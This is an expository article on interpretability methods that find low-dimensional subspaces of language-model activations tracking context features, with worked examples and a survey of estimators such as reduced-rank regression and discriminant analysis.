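# Finding low-dimensional subspaces that attribute neural network activations to context features

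## What does it mean to attribute activations to a context feature?

A neural network processes an input through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers called an activation. In a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, every token (a word or a piece of one) has a list called the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, this list has 4,096 numbers per token. They carry information about much more than the token itself, such as the language of the text, its topic, or the position of an item in a list. Context features are properties like these, which belong to the input or its surroundings and may influence the network. Attributing activations to a context feature means finding the part of those 4,096 numbers that varies with it. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, want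 that part to be small enough to inspect, monitor or edit.

The task starts from two matrices, H and C, each with one row for each of n inputs. Each row of H is an activation, a vector of d numbers. Each row of C is a context vector, which encodes the feature's value for that input in m numbers. The researcher supplies the context vectors, for instance from labels. If the feature is whether a text is French or English, one number is enough, such as +1 for French and −1 for English.

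An activation with d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a vector of length one, which amounts to a fixed weighting of the d numbers. A subspace consists of all combinations of k chosen directions, so it is a line through the origin for k = 1 and a plane for k = 2. It is convenient to choose directions that are perpendicular to one another. Such a set is an orthonormal basis, and its vectors form the columns of a d × k matrix U with UᵀU = I. The product HU then has k numbers per input where H had d. The problem is to find a U, with k far below d, such that HU predicts C. If the prediction is linear and the error is a sum of squares, this becomes

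minimise ‖C − HUB‖² over U and B, subject to UᵀU = I,

where B is a k × m matrix that turns coordinates in the subspace into context vectors, and where the researcher has first subtracted the average of each column from H and C.

Without a limit on k the problem is trivial, since with k = d the subspace is the whole space and doesn't narrow down where the feature is represented. The prediction also has to hold on new inputs, because when there are fewer inputs than dimensions, a linear map can usually fit any context vectors, even random ones.

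### A projection with numbers

The projection of an activation h onto the subspace is Ph, with P = UUᵀ. Multiplying h by Uᵀ gives its k coordinates in the subspace, and multiplying those by U gives a vector in the original d-dimensional space. *DePass* (2025), a method for tracing a model's output back to its internal parts, uses this projection to split each activation into Ph and a perpendicular remainder, (I − P)h.

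Take an activation of three numbers, h = (6, 3, 3), and the plane with basis vectors u₁ = (1, 2, 2)/3 and u₂ = (2, 1, −2)/3. The coordinates are

u₁·h = (6 + 6 + 6)/3 = 6 and u₂·h = (12 + 3 − 6)/3 = 3.

The projection is 6u₁ + 3u₂ = (4, 5, 2), and the remainder is (2, −2, 1). The squared length of h is 36 + 9 + 9 = 54 and that of the projection is 16 + 25 + 4 = 45, so the plane captures 45/54, or 83%, of the squared length of h. In general, this share is ‖Uᵀh‖²/‖h‖². The same ratio can be computed for vectors other than activations. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) averages it over gradients, which measure how sensitive an output is to each number in the activation. The paper uses one fixed rule to select subspaces, which have 4 to 16 dimensions depending on the model.

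A subspace can capture a large share of an activation's squared length and still be unrelated to the context. Suppose h came from a French text and its English translation gives h′ = (2, 1, 7), whose coordinates are 6 and −3. The direction u₁ captures 67% of the squared length of both activations but can't be used to tell them apart. The direction u₂ captures only 17%, but the whole difference between French and English lies along it. Dividing the u₂ coordinate by 3 gives the context vector exactly, with k = 1. Subtracting the column averages would remove a constant like the 6 along u₁, but it would not remove a direction that varies a lot for unrelated reasons, and such directions cause much of the difficulty in practice.

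### Why not single neurons?

A neuron corresponds to one coordinate of an activation. In the example, no neuron stands for French, so the simpler approach of looking for one would fail. All three coordinates change between the two texts (6 to 2, 3 to 1, 3 to 7), and all three also depend on whatever u₁ stands for.

Real networks are usually like this. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, reports that single neurons are typically polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. This is possible as long as each feature is active only rarely, and it leaves too few neurons for each feature to have its own.

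Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested how the choice of unit affects how cleanly two tasks can be separated in a network's activations. They trained small recurrent networks on several cognitive tasks and picked two with no computation in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. They then looked for two parts of the activation, each of which could be deleted to damage one task and spare the other. In networks whose neurons apply the tanh function, which squashes every value into the range from −1 to 1, parts made of whole neurons scored 0.00 on their index of clean separation, and a search for a better assignment of neurons reached 0.08. The score rose to 0.37 after a rotation of the activation space and to 0.47 after a more general linear map, because the networks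 separated the tasks along directions that don't line up with single neurons.

Networks with a different activation function, softplus, already scored 0.59 when whole neurons were the units. So the neuron is sometimes a reasonable unit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test. Searching over subspaces loses little even when the neuron is the right unit, because a single neuron is itself a direction, with a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere.

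### Features that need several dimensions

One direction is enough to distinguish French from English, but days of the week are harder. Numbering them along a line from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday puts Sunday as far as possible from Monday, the day that follows it. Placing the days on a circle solves this by giving day number a the context vector (cos 2πa/7, sin 2πa/7), so that m = 2. Both coordinates are needed because different days can share a value on one of them. For example, the cosine is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday.

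Language models arrange the days in this way too. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found the seven days in calendar order around a circle in the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and the twelve months in a circle as well. They also proposed a test for whether such a feature can be split into lower-dimensional parts. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent, and the parts of a code with one on/off number per dog breed might never be active together. The circle doesn't split in either way, because knowing the cosine of a day's angle leaves at most two possible values for its sine.

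The representation can still be linear in the sense that matters for subspace methods. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah separates the idea that features are one-dimensional from the idea that they behave linearly. Linear behavior requires that features combine by addition and that a stronger feature is a longer vector. A circle in a plane can meet both requirements, and the columns of a two-column U can span that plane.

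U identifies the plane but not its axes. If R is any 2 × 2 rotation, UR is another orthonormal basis for the same plane, and the projection is unchanged because URRᵀUᵀ = UUᵀ. Labelling the first column "weekend" and the second "midweek" would therefore be arbitrary without further evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists going from a claim about a subspace to claims about its individual directions as a common overclaim.

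The plane also doesn't settle what the points between the days represent. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" and "very late" push a day towards its neighbours on the circle, which suggested a continuous scale of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with clock times. Almost all of the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the weekday plane. Clock times shifted the days within the plane by at most 6.3 degrees, where neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases about the weather shifted them about as much. Moving an activation halfway to the next day along the circle changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move outside the plane changed it by one to two hours. The plane therefore represents which day it is, and clock time is represented in separate directions.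 Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are a discrete concept. For a continuous feature such as colour, the points in between may well be meaningful.

### Tracking a feature and using it

That last experiment changed an activation and observed the output, which the formula for U does not require. An attribution can mean that a subspace tracks a context feature, that is, the projection of the activation onto the subspace predicts the context vector. It can also mean that the network makes causal use of the subspace, that is, changing the projection changes the output as a change in the context feature would. To test for causal use, a researcher can take activations h and h′ from two inputs and run the rest of the network on h + P(h′ − h), which has the projection of h′ and everything else from h.

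The French and English activations show how the claims differ. Let P project onto u₂ alone. Replacing the u₂ coordinate of h, which is 3, with the −3 from the English text changes h from (6, 3, 3) to (2, 1, 7). If the next layer computes u₁·h, its output is 6 both before and after the swap, so u₂ tracks the language perfectly but does not affect the output. If the next layer computes (u₁ + u₂)·h instead, the output drops from 9 to 3. Both networks have the same H and the same C, so no analysis of H and C alone can distinguish them, even with more data.

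Trained networks behave like the first case surprisingly often. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained a small network to predict the next state of a swinging pendulum from its current one. A linear map from the hidden layer accounts for all of the variance in the pendulum's energy (R² = 1.00). Yet when they overwrote the activation along the energy direction with the value from another state, the change in the prediction had a correlation of −0.01 with the change in energy. This is plausible because angle and velocity already determine the next state, so the network doesn't need energy as a separate quantity. When they used the same frozen activations to predict the pendulum's turning point, which does depend on energy, the same overwriting gave a correlation of 0.97. Liao and Cao note that overwriting one direction can leave other copies of a quantity in place, so a failed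 swap is weaker evidence than a successful one.

The gap also appears with a context feature in a large language model. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B play both sides of research-planning conversations between people with four levels of expertise, which the speakers never stated. A linear classifier predicted the partner's level most accurately at layer 8 of 80, with an accuracy of 0.79 against 0.25 for guessing. Inserting the activation difference between two levels at that layer had an effect of 0.01 on the last layer, on a scale where 1 is complete transfer. Inserting it at layer 40 or later had an effect above 0.90, although the classifier was close to guessing at those layers. The exact layers deserve little weight, because the figures come from 28 synthetic conversations and the intervention inserted the full difference, not its projection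 onto a chosen subspace, but the size of the gap is harder to dismiss. Such gaps arise partly because the residual stream carries forward the output of earlier layers whether or not later layers use it.

Strong decodability is a standard between tracking and use. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, distinguishes it from weak decodability, where a signal correlated with the feature is present on ordinary inputs. Strong decodability requires the signal to keep tracking the feature when the factors that determine the feature are altered. A direction that seems to track topic but really tracks text length could pass on ordinary inputs and fail when someone varies only the topic. Even strong decodability doesn't establish whether the network acts on the signal.

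"Use" needs some care as well, because a model's answer can depend on a subspace without the model computing the answer in that subspace. Engels and colleagues edited the calendar circle at the day or month token in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, on questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation at that token. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B does ordinary addition rather than rotating around the circle, as those edits had suggested. To find the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 with the same mechanism it uses for other sums, then converts 14 to February. When they moved the relevant part of the activation from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered February. The addition takes place around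 layer 18 at the last token of the prompt, where no circle for the answer can reliably be found until layers 22 to 25.

The two findings are compatible if the model gets the question's starting month from the circle but does not use the circle to do the addition. Hu and colleagues similarly distinguish causal relevance, which a successful swap establishes, from causal role, which requires further experiments to determine.

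## Where do the context vectors come from?

Finding U requires a context vector for every input, and what a good fit shows depends on the source of those vectors. Researchers get them from human-assigned labels, averages of the network's own activations, the beliefs of an ideal predictor, or calculations on the network's weights.

### Human labels

A feature with g categories is usually encoded as an indicator vector, with a 1 for the category that applies and a 0 for the others. If the topics are law, sport and medicine, a text on sport gets (0, 1, 0). The entries always add up to 1, so one of them is redundant and the context vectors vary in only g − 1 dimensions. A plane is therefore enough for three topics, and a line is enough for two.

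*Controllable Context Sensitivity* (2024) is an example with two categories. Each prompt combines a false statement, such as "Paris is in England", with a question about it and an instruction to answer either from the prompt or from prior knowledge. Fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral-v0.3 and Gemma-2 followed the instruction with 85–95% accuracy. In each model, a single direction in one layer encodes which of the two sources the model uses.

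Producing such labels doesn't require looking at the activations, so a fit that holds on new inputs is evidence of a relation between H and C. Here the experimenter also chooses the instruction, so the same question can appear with either label, which rules out subject matter as the explanation for the fit. With labels on found text, subject matter could still explain it.

The way labels are coded can also assume a conclusion in advance. A researcher who gives the days of the week cosine and sine coordinates has already put them on a circle. If the average activations for the seven days span six dimensions, which is easy in a space of 4,096, a linear map can send them to any seven points, including points on a circle with the days in scrambled order. A successful regression onto the calendar circle then shows that the activations distinguish the days, but not that the network arranges them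 in calendar order. Adding more texts about the same seven days doesn't solve this problem. Indicator vectors are safer because they place all categories at the same distance from one another.

### Averages of the activations

Averaging requires no opinion about what a text is about. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, ran many texts of equal length through a transformer and split the activation at position t of text c into four terms:

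h(c,t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c,t).

The term μ is the average over all texts and positions. The term pos(t) is the average over all texts at position t, minus μ, and ctx(c) is the average over all positions in text c, minus μ. The residual is what remains. Statisticians use the same split in two-way analysis of variance.

In a small example, two texts have two tokens each. Text A has the activations (4, 5) and (4, 3), and text B has (2, −1) and (6, 1). The overall average μ is (4, 2). The first position averages (3, 2), and subtracting μ gives pos(1) = (−1, 0). Likewise, pos(2) = (1, 0). Text A averages (4, 4) and text B averages (4, 0), so ctx(A) = (0, 2) and ctx(B) = (0, −2). The first activation of text A is (4, 2) + (−1, 0) + (0, 2) plus a residual of (1, 1). The position vectors differ only in the first coordinate and the context vectors only in the second, a pattern that is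 hard to see in the four activations.

Song and Zhong applied this to several models with 6,400 text samples. They left out the first token, which attracts so much attention that it distorts the results, and the final layer, where the position term is usually insignificant. The table gives averages over layers. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

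| Model and texts | Estimated dimensions of the position term | Similarity of ctx between documents | Similarity of ctx within a document | Similarity of pos and ctx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, OpenWebText | 11.4 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 11.7 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2, OpenWebText | 9.4 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Llama 2, WikiText | 8.7 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Llama 2, GitHub | 8.7 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.19 |

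Position takes up about a dozen of GPT-2's 768 dimensions and even fewer of Llama 2's 4,096. In these measurements, each cluster of text vectors consists of passages from one source document. Song and Zhong describe the clusters as topics, but passages from one document also share an author, a format and a vocabulary, so the clusters are weaker evidence about topic than the name suggests. Song and Zhong also call the position and text vectors nearly orthogonal, which fits GPT-2 well. In Llama 2, the similarities between position and text vectors vary widely by layer and exceed the 0.1 or so that Song and Zhong give for random vectors.

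A context vector averaged from H is not independent evidence about H. The decomposition exists for any array of numbers, including random ones, and each activation contributes to its own text's average. Even if the activations were pure noise, they would predict these averages with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 1/T for texts of T tokens, which is 0.5 for two tokens but a negligible 0.002 for 512. The larger problem is interpreting ctx(c), because it contains everything that stays constant through a text and the calculation doesn't separate topic from the rest. The clusters are still a finding, since Song and Zhong averaged each passage separately and passages from the same document could have had very different averages.

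An intervention can supply the missing independence. In *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) computed position averages in the same way for variants of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. They then deleted pos(t) for the first four tokens inside the attention layers. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 7.56 to over 1,000 in a variant without built-in position encodings, and from 6.06 to over 1,000 in one with the rotary encodings that Llama models use. Deleting the text-specific part of the same tokens raised it only to 8.20 and 6.63, respectively. These models clearly depend on the position averages. But lost position information can't fully explain the increase, because deleting both μ and pos(t) in the rotary variant raised perplexity only to 12.28. Some of the increase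 probably comes from activations unlike any the model normally produces.

Averages over a label can also create a pattern that isn't there. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary prose while he pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated directions. Each direction stayed active for about 20 tokens on average, then switched to one of its two neighbours on a ring he had defined. He trained a small transformer on this text and averaged its activations for each of the eight states. Plotted along the two directions with the most variance, the averages formed a ring in the right order.

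Much of that ring was an artefact. Just after a switch, the activations still partly reflect the previous state, which is always a neighbour, so each average moves towards its neighbours. When Jerpelea used only tokens from before the first switch in each document, the ring disappeared from the plot. He then fitted a circle to the eight averages and compared all 2,520 possible orders of the states. The true order explained 38% of the variance between the averages, more than any other order. This method also addresses the problem with the calendar circle. It predicts activations from positions on the circle, so a scrambled order generally explains less, and seven days have only 360 possible orders to compare.

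### The beliefs of an ideal predictor

If the researcher knows the process that generated a text, the context vectors can come from probability theory. The standard choice is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. A predictor sees the tokens but not the states. Its belief state is the probability of each hidden state given all the tokens so far. Write the belief as a row vector η, and let entry (i, j) of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ be the probability that a process in state i emits token x and moves to state j. After token x, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

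η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1),

where 1 is a column of ones, so that the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a process with two states emits the letter F with probability 0.8 in state 1 and 0.2 in state 2, and then stays in the same state with probability 0.9. Starting from a belief of (0.5, 0.5), one F moves the belief to (0.74, 0.26) and a second F moves it to (0.84, 0.16). These pairs are the context vectors, and they depend only on the tokens and the process, not on the network. The researcher then fits a linear map from the residual stream to the beliefs.

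The ideal belief isn't necessarily the right target at every layer. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer transformers on Mess3, a family of processes with three states and three tokens. The final activations closely matched the geometry of the belief states, but the activations after attention and before the rest of the layer formed a different pattern. Attention adds up separate contributions from earlier tokens, whereas Bayes' rule updates the belief one token at a time. Piotrowski and colleagues derived the intermediate pattern by starting from the belief before any tokens are seen and adding an independent correction for each token. A poor fit to the ideal belief can therefore mean that the network is partway through computing it.

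Large language models also develop such representations for processes they first encounter in a prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. For each sequence, they fitted a linear map on 1,000 of the last 5,000 positions and tested it on the other 4,000. At the best layer, R² ranged from 0.83 to 0.99. It was extremely low when they shuffled the beliefs across positions or replaced them with random ones.

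Beliefs are similar at neighbouring positions, so choosing test positions at random could inflate R². When one continuous block was used for training and another for testing, the median R² fell only from 0.986 to 0.970, and on new sequences it was 0.976. The results were less robust for one process family, Arch. For its slowest-changing version in Qwen3.5-9B, R² fell from 0.88 to 0.64 with continuous blocks.

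The most important control is for next-token probabilities, which any good predictor has to represent. In the two-state example, the belief (0.74, 0.26) implies that the next letter is F with probability 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644. We can also recover the belief from 0.644, so a network that represented only the next-token probability would fit just as well. Mess3 has the same problem. Another family, Wing, has three states but only two tokens, so its beliefs have two free numbers while its next-token probabilities have one. Different beliefs can therefore imply the same prediction.

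Balcells and colleagues therefore measured how well the true next-token probabilities, or their logarithms, predict the belief on their own. In Wing and another family, Strata, the activations predicted it better than either. In Arch, the activations had an advantage over the plain probabilities in roughly half of the versions. For most processes and models, the advantage was large where, in theory, next-token probabilities leave much of the belief undetermined, and close to zero where they leave little undetermined (correlations of 0.85 to 1.00). This pattern is more convincing than any single R², since a regression's general flexibility wouldn't produce it. Balcells and colleagues also shifted activations along a belief direction that leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged. Later layers retained the shift, particularly when it was made in the second half of the network. It is still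 unknown whether the extra information affects predictions further ahead.

High R² values can also occur without any learning. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), which studies transformers trained on the output of interacting agents, a linear map recovered the beliefs about two agents with an R² of at least 0.83 before training and at least 0.998 after it. The untrained R² can be high because an untrained transformer already mixes the preceding tokens into its activations, and a belief is a function of those tokens. Comparing against shuffled beliefs doesn't rule this out, because shuffling breaks the link between beliefs and tokens, so even an untrained network would score above that baseline. The R² also needs to be compared with that of an untrained copy of the network.

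The evidence from natural-looking text is weaker. Jerpelea knew the process behind his eight states, so he could calculate the ideal belief at every token. The best layer of his transformer predicted this belief with an R² of 0.49. The state it rated most probable was correct 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal predictor. A second transformer, trained on text in which the state switched to any of the other seven with equal probability, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the fit therefore comes from recognising the current state in recent tokens, and only the difference of 0.08 suggests that the first transformer had learned which states tend to follow which. The two transformers performed alike before the first switch, where that knowledge is useless.

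### Several beliefs at once

Text usually depends on many hidden variables, and representing a joint belief about them takes many dimensions. Five variables with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, so a joint belief needs 242 dimensions. But if the variables are independent given the tokens, the joint belief is the product of five separate beliefs, which need two dimensions each, or ten in total.

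In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested which of the two a transformer learns. They ran five such processes in parallel and merged the five outputs at each step into one of 432 tokens, so nothing in the data marked the separate parts. Before training, it took about 100 dimensions to capture 95% of the variance in the activations. After training, it took 11, close to the factored prediction. To find the subspace for one process, they varied its output while holding the other four fixed, subtracted the average activation, and took the directions with the most variance. The dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14, but together the subspaces spanned only 12, so they were nearly perpendicular but shared some directions.

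The transformers still tended to use separate subspaces when doing so reduced their accuracy. Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes the beliefs about the five processes depend on one another. The transformers still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions early on, then expanded them later if the noise was strong. Together, these experiments are strong evidence for separate subspaces. But they can't show whether the subspaces hold beliefs or next-output probabilities, because in every experiment each process's belief corresponds one-to-one with the probabilities of its next output.

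In pretrained language models, the subspaces appear less cleanly separated. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) examined context variables that change independently of one another and found that their subspaces are not perpendicular and carry overlapping information. Deleting one variable's subspace may therefore damage the model's information about another.

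### Summaries derived from the weights

The weights offer a route that needs almost no activations. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, studied the first layer of GPT-2 Small, where attention heads collect information from earlier tokens. Each head takes a weighted average over those tokens. To a good approximation, the weight of the token at position i is

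pos(i) · content(i) / Σⱼ pos(j) · content(j),

where pos(i) depends on where the token is and content(i) on which token it is. The sum in the denominator is the obstacle to a simple description, because through it every token affects the weight of every other.

Six of the twelve heads spread their attention over hundreds of tokens and depend only weakly on content. For these heads the denominator is an average over so many tokens that it hardly changes between texts with similar vocabulary, much as the average of many dice rolls hardly changes. Gibson measured it once, on a single calibration text, and treated it as a constant. Each token then makes a fixed contribution to each neuron in the next part of the layer, and the combined effect of the six heads on neuron j is

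Σᵢ pos(i) · contribution(j, token i).

Gibson calls this approximation, a weighted word count of the surrounding text, a contextual circuit. The contributions come from the weights, so one can list the tokens that contribute most, positively or negatively, to any neuron. Neurons with many large contributions are candidates for context features, and Gibson found hundreds of them. Neuron 704 gets its largest positive contributions from tokens such as "British", "colour" and "Labour", and its largest negative ones from "color", "Texas" and "program". He interprets it as a detector of Commonwealth as opposed to American English. It was inactive on the calibration text, so a search through activations on that text would have missed it.

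On 1,000 other texts, the approximation had a median correlation of 0.95 with the true contribution of the six heads and left a median of 14% of the variance unexplained. It was worse for texts with an unusual share of common words such as "the". For example, it consistently underestimated the effect of a Bible passage on a neuron that responds to religious text. Gibson analysed only the first layer, and he considers models with rotary encodings, such as the Llama family, much harder to treat this way.

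Within those limits, the result provides a different kind of evidence from a regression. The neuron's input weights give a direction in the residual stream that the neuron responds to, and the word count explains how activation along that direction arises. People still have to judge what the direction represents. The tokens that lower neuron 704's activation include "baseball", "Seattle" and "GOP" as well as American spellings. Because the contributions add up, in a report on Seattle baseball written in British spelling, the spellings would raise the activation while "Seattle" and "baseball" lowered it.

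## How is the subspace computed from means and covariances?

A researcher can compute U directly from H and C, without iterative training. The standard methods need little more than two matrices, both computed after subtracting the column means from H and C. The first is the covariance matrix of the activations, Σ = HᵀH/n, which has the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariances between coordinates off the diagonal. The second, K = HᵀC/n, contains the covariances between the activations and the context vectors.

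These matrices give two subspaces. The columns of K span the directions in which the average activation shifts as the context changes. The columns of Σ⁻¹K are the weightings of the activation that best predict the context. The two subspaces can differ greatly, even in a very small network.

### An example with two neurons

Suppose a context c is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and a network has two neurons with activations

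h₁ = c + z and h₂ = z + e,

where z is a nuisance that affects both neurons (text length, say) and e is noise. Both have an average of zero and are independent of c and of each other. The variance of z is 4 and that of e is 1. Each neuron then has a variance of 5, and their covariance is 4 because they share z. Only h₁ covaries with c, so K = (1, 0). In the table, R² is the part of each combination's variance that comes from c.

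| Direction | Combination of the neurons | R² for c |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance, (1, 0) | c + z | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| Discriminant, (5, −4) | 5c + z − 4e | 25/45 = 0.56 |
| First principal component, (1, 1) | c + 2z + e | 1/18 = 0.06 |
| Second principal component, (1, −1) | c − e | 1/2 = 0.50 |

The discriminant direction is Σ⁻¹K up to a constant, and no other linear combination predicts c better. The second neuron contains no information about c, but it measures z, so subtracting it from the first neuron cancels most of the nuisance. The first principal component, the direction with the most variance, is nearly useless for predicting c because most of the variance comes from z. Reducing activations to their top principal components before looking for a feature can therefore discard the feature.

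The next table groups the main estimators by the subspace they return when k is large enough to keep every direction. With a smaller k, they also differ in which directions they drop.

| Method | What it maximises | Full subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components of class means | Squared distances of the class means from the overall mean | Span of K |
| Covariance of H with C | Squared covariances between coordinates and context numbers | Span of K |
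| Orthogonal Procrustes | Covariance of each coordinate with its own context number | Span of K |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Variance between classes relative to variance within them | Span of Σ⁻¹K |
| Reduced-rank regression | Variance of the context vectors that the subspace predicts | Span of Σ⁻¹K |
| Canonical correlation | Correlation between a combination of activations and one of context numbers | Span of Σ⁻¹K |

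Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) found in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* that the choice affects how completely the subspace contains a feature.

### Methods based on K

For a feature with g categories, let μⱼ be the average activation for category j and μ the overall average. The differences μⱼ − μ form the columns of a matrix M. After projection onto the k orthonormal columns of U, their total squared length is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of UᵀMMᵀU. This is largest when the columns of U are the top k eigenvectors of MMᵀ. These eigenvectors are the first k columns of L in the singular value decomposition M = LSGᵀ, where L and G have orthonormal columns and S is diagonal with non-negative entries in decreasing order.

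Like indicator vectors, class means vary in at most g − 1 dimensions. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) averaged activations on competition mathematics problems within each of eleven languages, which limits the language subspace to ten dimensions. They also tried a method without this limit, in which they subtracted from each activation the average over all translations of the same problem, scaled the remainder to length one, and took principal components. At layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B, ten of these components captured 47.9% of the squared length of the differences between translations, and 100 captured 74.0%. A random subspace of 100 dimensions captured 2.8%. Translating a problem evidently changes its activation in many ways that the language averages miss, although some of those changes concern the wording of that problem rather than the language.

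The covariance method works for any context vectors, not just categories. It maximises ‖UᵀK‖², so the solution is the first k left singular vectors of K. If the context vectors are indicators, column j of K is pⱼ(μⱼ − μ), where pⱼ is the share of inputs in category j. If the method keeps all directions, it therefore spans the same subspace as the category means. If it keeps fewer, rare categories have less influence on which directions it keeps.

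Orthogonal Procrustes places the context vectors in activation space, with one direction for each context number, and minimises their distance from the activations:

minimise ‖H − CUᵀ‖² subject to UᵀU = I, with k = m.

Since U doesn't change lengths, the squared distance equals ‖H‖² + ‖C‖² − 2n·tr(UᵀK), and only the last term depends on U. If K has the singular value decomposition LSGᵀ, then tr(UᵀK) is a sum of the singular values, each multiplied by a number no larger than 1. Setting U = LGᵀ makes all these numbers equal to 1, so it is the solution. When the columns of K are linearly independent, U spans the same subspace as before, but each of its columns now corresponds to a column of C. For the weekday plane, the first column of U would correspond to the cosine and the second to the sine. Minimising ‖HU − C‖² instead has no such formula in general, because the length of HU depends on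 the subspace that U spans.

### Methods based on Σ⁻¹K

Reduced-rank regression solves the original problem of minimising ‖C − HUB‖². The product UB is a d × m matrix of rank at most k, meaning that its columns span at most k dimensions. Any matrix of that rank can take the form UB with orthonormal U, so the condition UᵀU = I excludes nothing. Wu and Pillow (2025), in *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication*, give a solution in three steps:

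1. Compute the ordinary least-squares coefficients, A = Σ⁻¹K.
2. Find the top k principal components of the predictions HA, and put them in the columns of an m × k matrix V.
3. Replace A by AVVᵀ.

The columns of AV span the subspace, and making them orthonormal gives U. The procedure works because the least-squares errors C − HA are perpendicular to every column of H. By Pythagoras,

‖C − HUB‖² = ‖C − HA‖² + ‖HA − HUB‖².

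The first term doesn't depend on U, so the task is to approximate the predictions HA as well as possible with rank k.

Reduced-rank regression accounts for how much each activation varies, while the best rank-k approximation of the coefficients A does not. Suppose two uncorrelated activations, h₁ and h₂, have variances of 100 and 1, and the two context numbers are 0.2h₁ and h₂. With k = 1, approximating A keeps h₂ because its coefficient is 1, compared with 0.2 for h₁. But the first context number has a variance of 0.04 × 100 = 4 and the second a variance of 1, so reduced-rank regression keeps h₁. This explains 80% of the total variance, compared with 20% for keeping h₂.

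With a single context number, reduced-rank regression is ordinary regression. It is most useful when C has many related columns. Paris and Finn (2026) used it in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* to study how much of a language model's activation helps predict the brain activity of people hearing the same words. Each row of H came from a word in a story or film, and C contained the responses at many electrodes or points in a brain scan. They fitted the subspace at ranks that generally doubled at each step, trained a new predictor on the projected activations, and scored it on held-out data. They then looked for the lowest rank at which both poorly predicted and well-predicted sites reached 99% of their best score.

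In recordings from nine people listening to a 30-minute podcast, this rank was 20 on average. Across three datasets, 1–3% of the activation's dimensions were enough, and a low-rank fit often predicted better than the full activation. Principal components generally needed hundreds of dimensions, so the problem with (1, 1) in the two-neuron example also occurs at full scale. For the podcast and the brain scans, a subspace fitted to the other participants' data needed about as few dimensions as one fitted with the held-out person's data.

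The figure of 20 depends on the recordings as well as the language models. Paris and Finn point out that coarse recordings may contain too little signal to reveal more dimensions. The subspace also retained information about the loudness of the speech, although the models received only a transcript. Some properties of the words presumably correlate with loudness, and a regression keeps any information that helps predict C.

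Linear discriminant analysis handles categorical features by finding a direction w along which the class means are far apart compared with the spread inside each class. If Σ_w is the average covariance within the classes, the solution for two classes is Σ_w⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). In the two-neuron example, c adds 1 to the variance of h₁, so the first 5 in the covariance matrix becomes 4 in Σ_w. The means differ by (2, 0), and the solution is (2.5, −2), which is the direction (5, −4) again. With more classes, the solutions are the top eigenvectors of Σ_w⁻¹Σ_b, where Σ_b is the covariance of the class means. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) notes that if the classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix, no score separates two of them better than the projection onto their two-class solution.

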